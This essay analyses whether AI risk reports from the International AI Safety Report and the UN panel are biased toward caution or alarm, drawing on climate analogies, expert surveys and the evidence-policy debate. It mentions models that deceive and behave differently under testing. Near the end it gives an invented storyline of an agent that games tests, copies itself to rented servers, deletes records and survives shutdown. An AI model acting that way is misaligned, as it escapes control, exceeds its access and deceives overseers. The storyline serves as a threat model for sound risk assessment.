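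Her remarks don't show how strong the pull was. She said that the panel built "toward the center", but also that the report contained the minimum everyone agreed on. These can differ. Among the ten invented climate authors, the median estimate was 5%, but the agreed minimum was "at least 1%". Ressa also had a reason to stress the panel's caution to journalists, because caution makes a warning more credible. Nobody can check her account without the members' estimates from before they negotiated.

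### Do the climate explanations carry over?

There is some evidence of restraint. Ressa said the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). But the panel's summary still warned of "catastrophic outcomes", which doesn't suggest a strong aversion to dramatic conclusions. AI researchers also face less of a taboo against warning of catastrophe than John Mercer did when he warned about West Antarctica in 1978. Bengio and hundreds of others signed the public statement about extinction, and he still went on to lead both reports.

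The argument that fear of crying wolf makes AI risk reports more cautious rests so far only on an analogy with climate and ozone science. After its failed ozone warning in 1992, NASA said it would wait until it had a complete story. Bengio and Ressa said nothing like that at their briefing. Ressa worried that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and that louder claims drown them out.

Outside pressure probably works differently on the AI reports, because governments cannot edit them. Bengio told reporters that the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries showed how mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that people who had seen this advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. Governments can still withhold support. Bengio says the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 safety report but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether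 the United States objected to the content, and there is no evidence that the writers softened anything to keep its support.

Companies may have more influence, because they hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Even independent authors cannot assess failures that companies do not disclose.

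The demand for established evidence is the best-supported explanation. Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", including early signs of deception and of models recognising when someone was testing them. The changes to the safety report's section on loss of control fit this explanation, since the 2026 edition added experiments and left out a theoretical argument. Authors who prefer demonstrated dangers to predicted ones will tend to report a danger late. Bengio made a similar criticism of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, telling reporters that waiting for solid data had earned them a good reputation but might not suit a technology that changes this fast.

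The need for agreement is harder to separate from the demand for evidence. Ressa described the need for agreement directly, yet the United Nations panel still published sharply conflicting numbers on the economy. It reported one estimate that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and one scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It published no similar range for loss of control. The most likely reason is that economists had produced models the panel could cite, whereas estimates of the chance of losing control are mostly opinions. If so, the type of evidence mattered more than the amount of disagreement. Time may have mattered too, since Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and leaving out a contested number is quicker than negotiating over it.

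The International AI Safety Report does not depend on agreement the way consensus climate assessments do, because its writers and Chair have the final say. Any caution in it is more likely to come from their standard of evidence or judgement.

### How much evidence is enough?

AI researchers and politicians are already arguing about that standard. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

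Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that governments systematically neglect some dangers when they demand too much of it before acting. Researchers don't study all dangers equally, and some dangers are hard to measure. For example, training a chatbot not to make openly hateful statements is relatively easy, but subtler biases survive the training. Other dangers have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of its good record. A shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the record was weak evidence of safety.

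They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. This is a good reason to check the article's argument closely, but does not show that it is wrong.

Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, and often just requires them to disclose information, as nutrition labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering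 the most advanced systems, reporting incidents, paying for independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the same evidence could justify one kind of rule and not the other. Suppose that registration costs society 1 unit and, if a suspected danger is real, would prevent 100 units of harm because officials would notice it sooner. A ban costs 50 units and would prevent 1,000. Registration is worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1% (1 ÷ 100), and the ban is worth its cost if that chance exceeds 5% (50 ÷ 1,000). A government that puts the chance at 2% should require registration and hold off on the ban.

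Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Fifteen requirements together take more work than one, and officials may mistake a complete file for a safe system. But they are right that companies have little reason to document dangers voluntarily. They quote legal advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help an opponent in court.

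Supporters of evidence-based policy hold a narrower position than its critics sometimes suggest. Rishi Bommasani and his 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and also called for registration, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group did not specify what regulators should do about any of these. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. This brings the two sides close on process rules.

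They disagree more about dangers that nobody has observed. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. They think policymakers should avoid committing themselves based on speculative numbers. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until researchers understand the "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The best argument for this side is that restrictions also do harm, and a government allowed to act on any imaginable danger can justify almost any restriction.

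A high bar of evidence affects other risks as well as catastrophic ones. A senior adviser at a Stanford University centre used the same argument against rules on discrimination by AI. But it affects catastrophic risks most, because the first clear evidence may be a catastrophe that governments wanted to prevent, whereas evidence of discrimination builds up case by case.

A government that bans a system on weak evidence may do damage, but a report that describes weak evidence and labels it as weak restricts nobody. The standard that Bommasani and his colleagues propose for committal policies would therefore be wrong for deciding what to include in an assessment. The UN panel calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it.

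### In which direction have experts been wrong?

If experts keep underestimating AI, a report that reflects their central view will probably understate what AI can do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, found that both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. In 2026 the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent results again suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

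Other forecasts show a less consistent pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that survey respondents' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on AI's prominence as a public issue. Late in 2025 the same organisation, known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world around 2027, also pushed back its estimate of when programming would be fully automated by a few years.

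None of these forecasts is about catastrophe, which only opinion surveys have covered. The largest survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. The table shows some of its results alongside those of a much smaller survey of people attending a 2026 meeting on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

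| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar | Median 5%, or 10% in one version of the question |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Share giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2047 (2060 in the 2022 survey) |
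| AI researchers, 2023 | Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2116 (2164 in the 2022 survey) |
| 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk, 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, possibly including causes other than AI | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The third and fourth rows show answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question. Small changes in a question can evidently affect the answers more than a year of news about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly objects to the framing of the extinction questions, and also to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar answers, and that 95% of people who started the survey finished it,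 so pessimists cannot have skewed the result by staying while others dropped out. That reply does not address people who ignored the invitation, or show that people who are good at building AI systems are also good at predicting what those systems will do to humanity.

Even so, the median estimate in a published survey of thousands of researchers was 5%, while the 2026 safety report's section on loss of control contains no number. A reader who takes "hypothesised" scenarios to mean a negligible chance will have a lower estimate than the median researcher. The survey measures opinions, and extinction is not the same as loss of control, but the report could have included the figure with both warnings.

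### Why fast progress doesn't prove that catastrophe is likelier

An AI catastrophe can happen only if AI systems are capable enough to cause one, they do something harmful, and people fail to stop them. Suppose experts see a 20% chance that AI will be capable of escaping human control by 2035, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Their overall estimate is 2%. If the true figures are 60% and 2%, the experts have underestimated the chance of that capability by a factor of three and still overestimated the overall chance of catastrophe, which is 1.2%. But if rapid progress leaves too little time to develop safeguards, the chance of catastrophe given that capability might be 15% instead of 2%, and the overall chance would be 9%.

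Researchers' answers suggest that they judge the risk of extinction separately from how soon AI will outperform people. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%.

Economists may also disagree more about the effects of AI than about its progress. The United Nations panel cites a study in which forecasters disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI, and little about how advanced AI would become. At the briefing, Bengio said the opposite, that economists usually reach different conclusions because they picture different futures for AI itself. If the study is right and the same pattern holds for loss of control, better forecasts of benchmark scores will not settle how dangerous AI is.

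### Could the reports exaggerate the danger?

Consensus could also pull a report toward alarm if most of its authors started out alarmed. People rarely choose a career in AI safety unless they think the danger is serious, which may explain much of the gap between the 5% and 25% medians in the table. They may also know more about the subject. Either way, a panel's central view depends on who is on it. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa are both active in policy debates, and that his role was to warn that progress could be very fast and that the world is not ready for it.

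However, the 2025 safety report's author list, as cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), includes Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who hold three different positions in the dispute over evidence. This makes it less likely that a single faction wrote the report, though the list does not show whose arguments prevailed.

Company leaders have mixed incentives. Leaders who warn that a future system might escape human control also tell investors that it will be powerful, but they have good commercial reason to keep quiet about defects in products they already sell. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts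 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That forecast used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform the best professionals in almost every kind of desk work. A report that adopted the company leaders' views would therefore predict much faster progress than most experts expect, though the experts' record on benchmarks is a reason not to treat their opinion as the truth.

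Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader case against alarm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish between what a system can do and how much power people give it. A bank could have a highly capable AI system and still not let it move money without approval. They therefore think people can keep control with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They favour making society more resilient over restricting who can develop AI.

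If they are right, an assessment that treats each gain in capability as a gain in danger exaggerates the risk. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and power grids, but less so for AI companies, which have adopted their own products quickly and reportedly use them to write most of their new code. An agent with access to its developer's computers could cause trouble long before cautious industries adopt anything similar.

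### Where the climate analogy fails

Climate scientists can test a claim about warming against physics. They know roughly how much heat carbon dioxide traps, and they can check a high estimate of climate sensitivity against evidence from the last ice age. AI researchers have no comparable equation linking the computing power used to train a model to the chance that it will deceive people. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was too little evidence to determine whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would develop into a risk of losing control.

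The AI reports also lack precedents. Antarctic ice has melted before, and its history limits what scientists can plausibly claim about it, but there is no record of a society losing control of an advanced AI system. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring ice. Reassuring test results may therefore understate the risk, whether or not a report's writers tend to avoid dramatic conclusions.

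Rapid progress can also make a report understate AI's abilities, even if its authors aren't biased. According to the UN panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between threefold and eightfold in the year between two annual reports. A description that is accurate when the authors stop collecting evidence can therefore be too mild a few months later. Frequent reports partly make up for this, since authors can correct a mistake within a year, while the IPCC needs at least five years.

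AI experts also disagree more widely than climate scientists do. Most climate scientists accept a climate sensitivity near 3°C, and even James Hansen's much-disputed estimate is only about 50% higher. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues studied, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A summary of "the expert view" is less informative when experts disagree this much, because another expert might give a quite different answer.

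### Testing three remedies

Bengio and colleagues say research on loss of control lacks detailed threat models (accounts of how it could happen) and estimates of uncertainty. Storylines could help provide the threat models, and published distributions of expert judgement could help provide the estimates. A third remedy, signed minority statements, would show who disagrees with the joint text and why. One invented case is enough to compare the three remedies. In it, experts assess whether, by the end of 2035, an AI agent will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running for 30 days despite efforts to shut it down.

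In one possible storyline, a company lets an AI agent maintain its software and gives it the passwords it needs. During training the agent was rewarded for finishing its tasks, and it has come to treat being replaced as an obstacle. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Once deployed, it rents servers elsewhere, copies itself to them and deletes the records. The company discovers this three weeks later and switches off the original, but the copies keep running.

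Specialists can check each step of the storyline. If the model's files take up one terabyte, an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second could send them out in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 100 days, which gives the company much more time to notice. The storyline therefore shows how a specific safeguard, the data limit, would help. Sceptics can also say which step they doubt. They might accept that an agent could want to escape, for example, but doubt that it could pay for servers without anyone noticing. However, the storyline cannot show how likely the escape is, and it leaves out every other route, including "passive" loss of control.

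To estimate the probability, the authors could ask 20 experts for separate, anonymous answers, as the sea-level researchers did. Suppose 11 of them say 0.1%, five say 5% and four say 40%. The median is 0.1%. The mean is

(11 × 0.1% + 5 × 5% + 4 × 40%) ÷ 20 = 9.3%

The mean is 93 times the median, and a government could justify very different policies with the two figures. The most useful fact is that the experts fall into three groups, and a sentence such as "expert opinion varies greatly" is true but leaves that out. The report should therefore include a simple chart of all 20 answers. The experts should also be asked the question in more than one way, given how much the wording changed the answers in the 2023 survey.

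Weighting experts' answers by their track records would be difficult, since nobody has a record of predicting escapes by AI agents. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate about benchmarks and then look at their views on other subjects. This could help, but a person who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about how carefully companies monitor their servers. As with ice sheets, the result would deserve low confidence and should be labeled that way.

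Signed minority statements would add the experts' reasons. Knott's *2025 AI Safety Report* quotes the 2025 safety report's statement that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". That is honest, but readers can't tell which findings are disputed. In the invented case, the four experts who said 40% could sign a paragraph arguing that companies are giving agents access faster than they are improving their monitoring, and stating what evidence would change the experts' minds. Some of the 11 who said 0.1% could sign their own. Bengio set a small precedent in the 2025 report when he added a note under his own name about OpenAI's o3.

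Signatures have drawbacks. Some of the UN panel's members might face pressure at home for signing an unwelcome statement, as Ben Santer did for his chapter in 1995. One famous signatory could outweigh 16 less famous colleagues. Once dissenters have a separate place for their views, the majority may also feel free to remove their concerns from the main text, which would make the summary milder. Authors could guard against this by stating in the summary how many members signed each statement.

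A report with room for only one of these remedies should publish the distribution of answers. This requires no agreement, protects respondents, and shows how large the worried minority and the calm majority are. A short storyline beside it would make clear which event the numbers describe.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could try this with its next annual report, which is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Its 40 members could submit anonymous estimates before they start drafting and publish them with the finished text. Readers could then compare the two to see whether the members had settled on the middle of their views or on the minimum.
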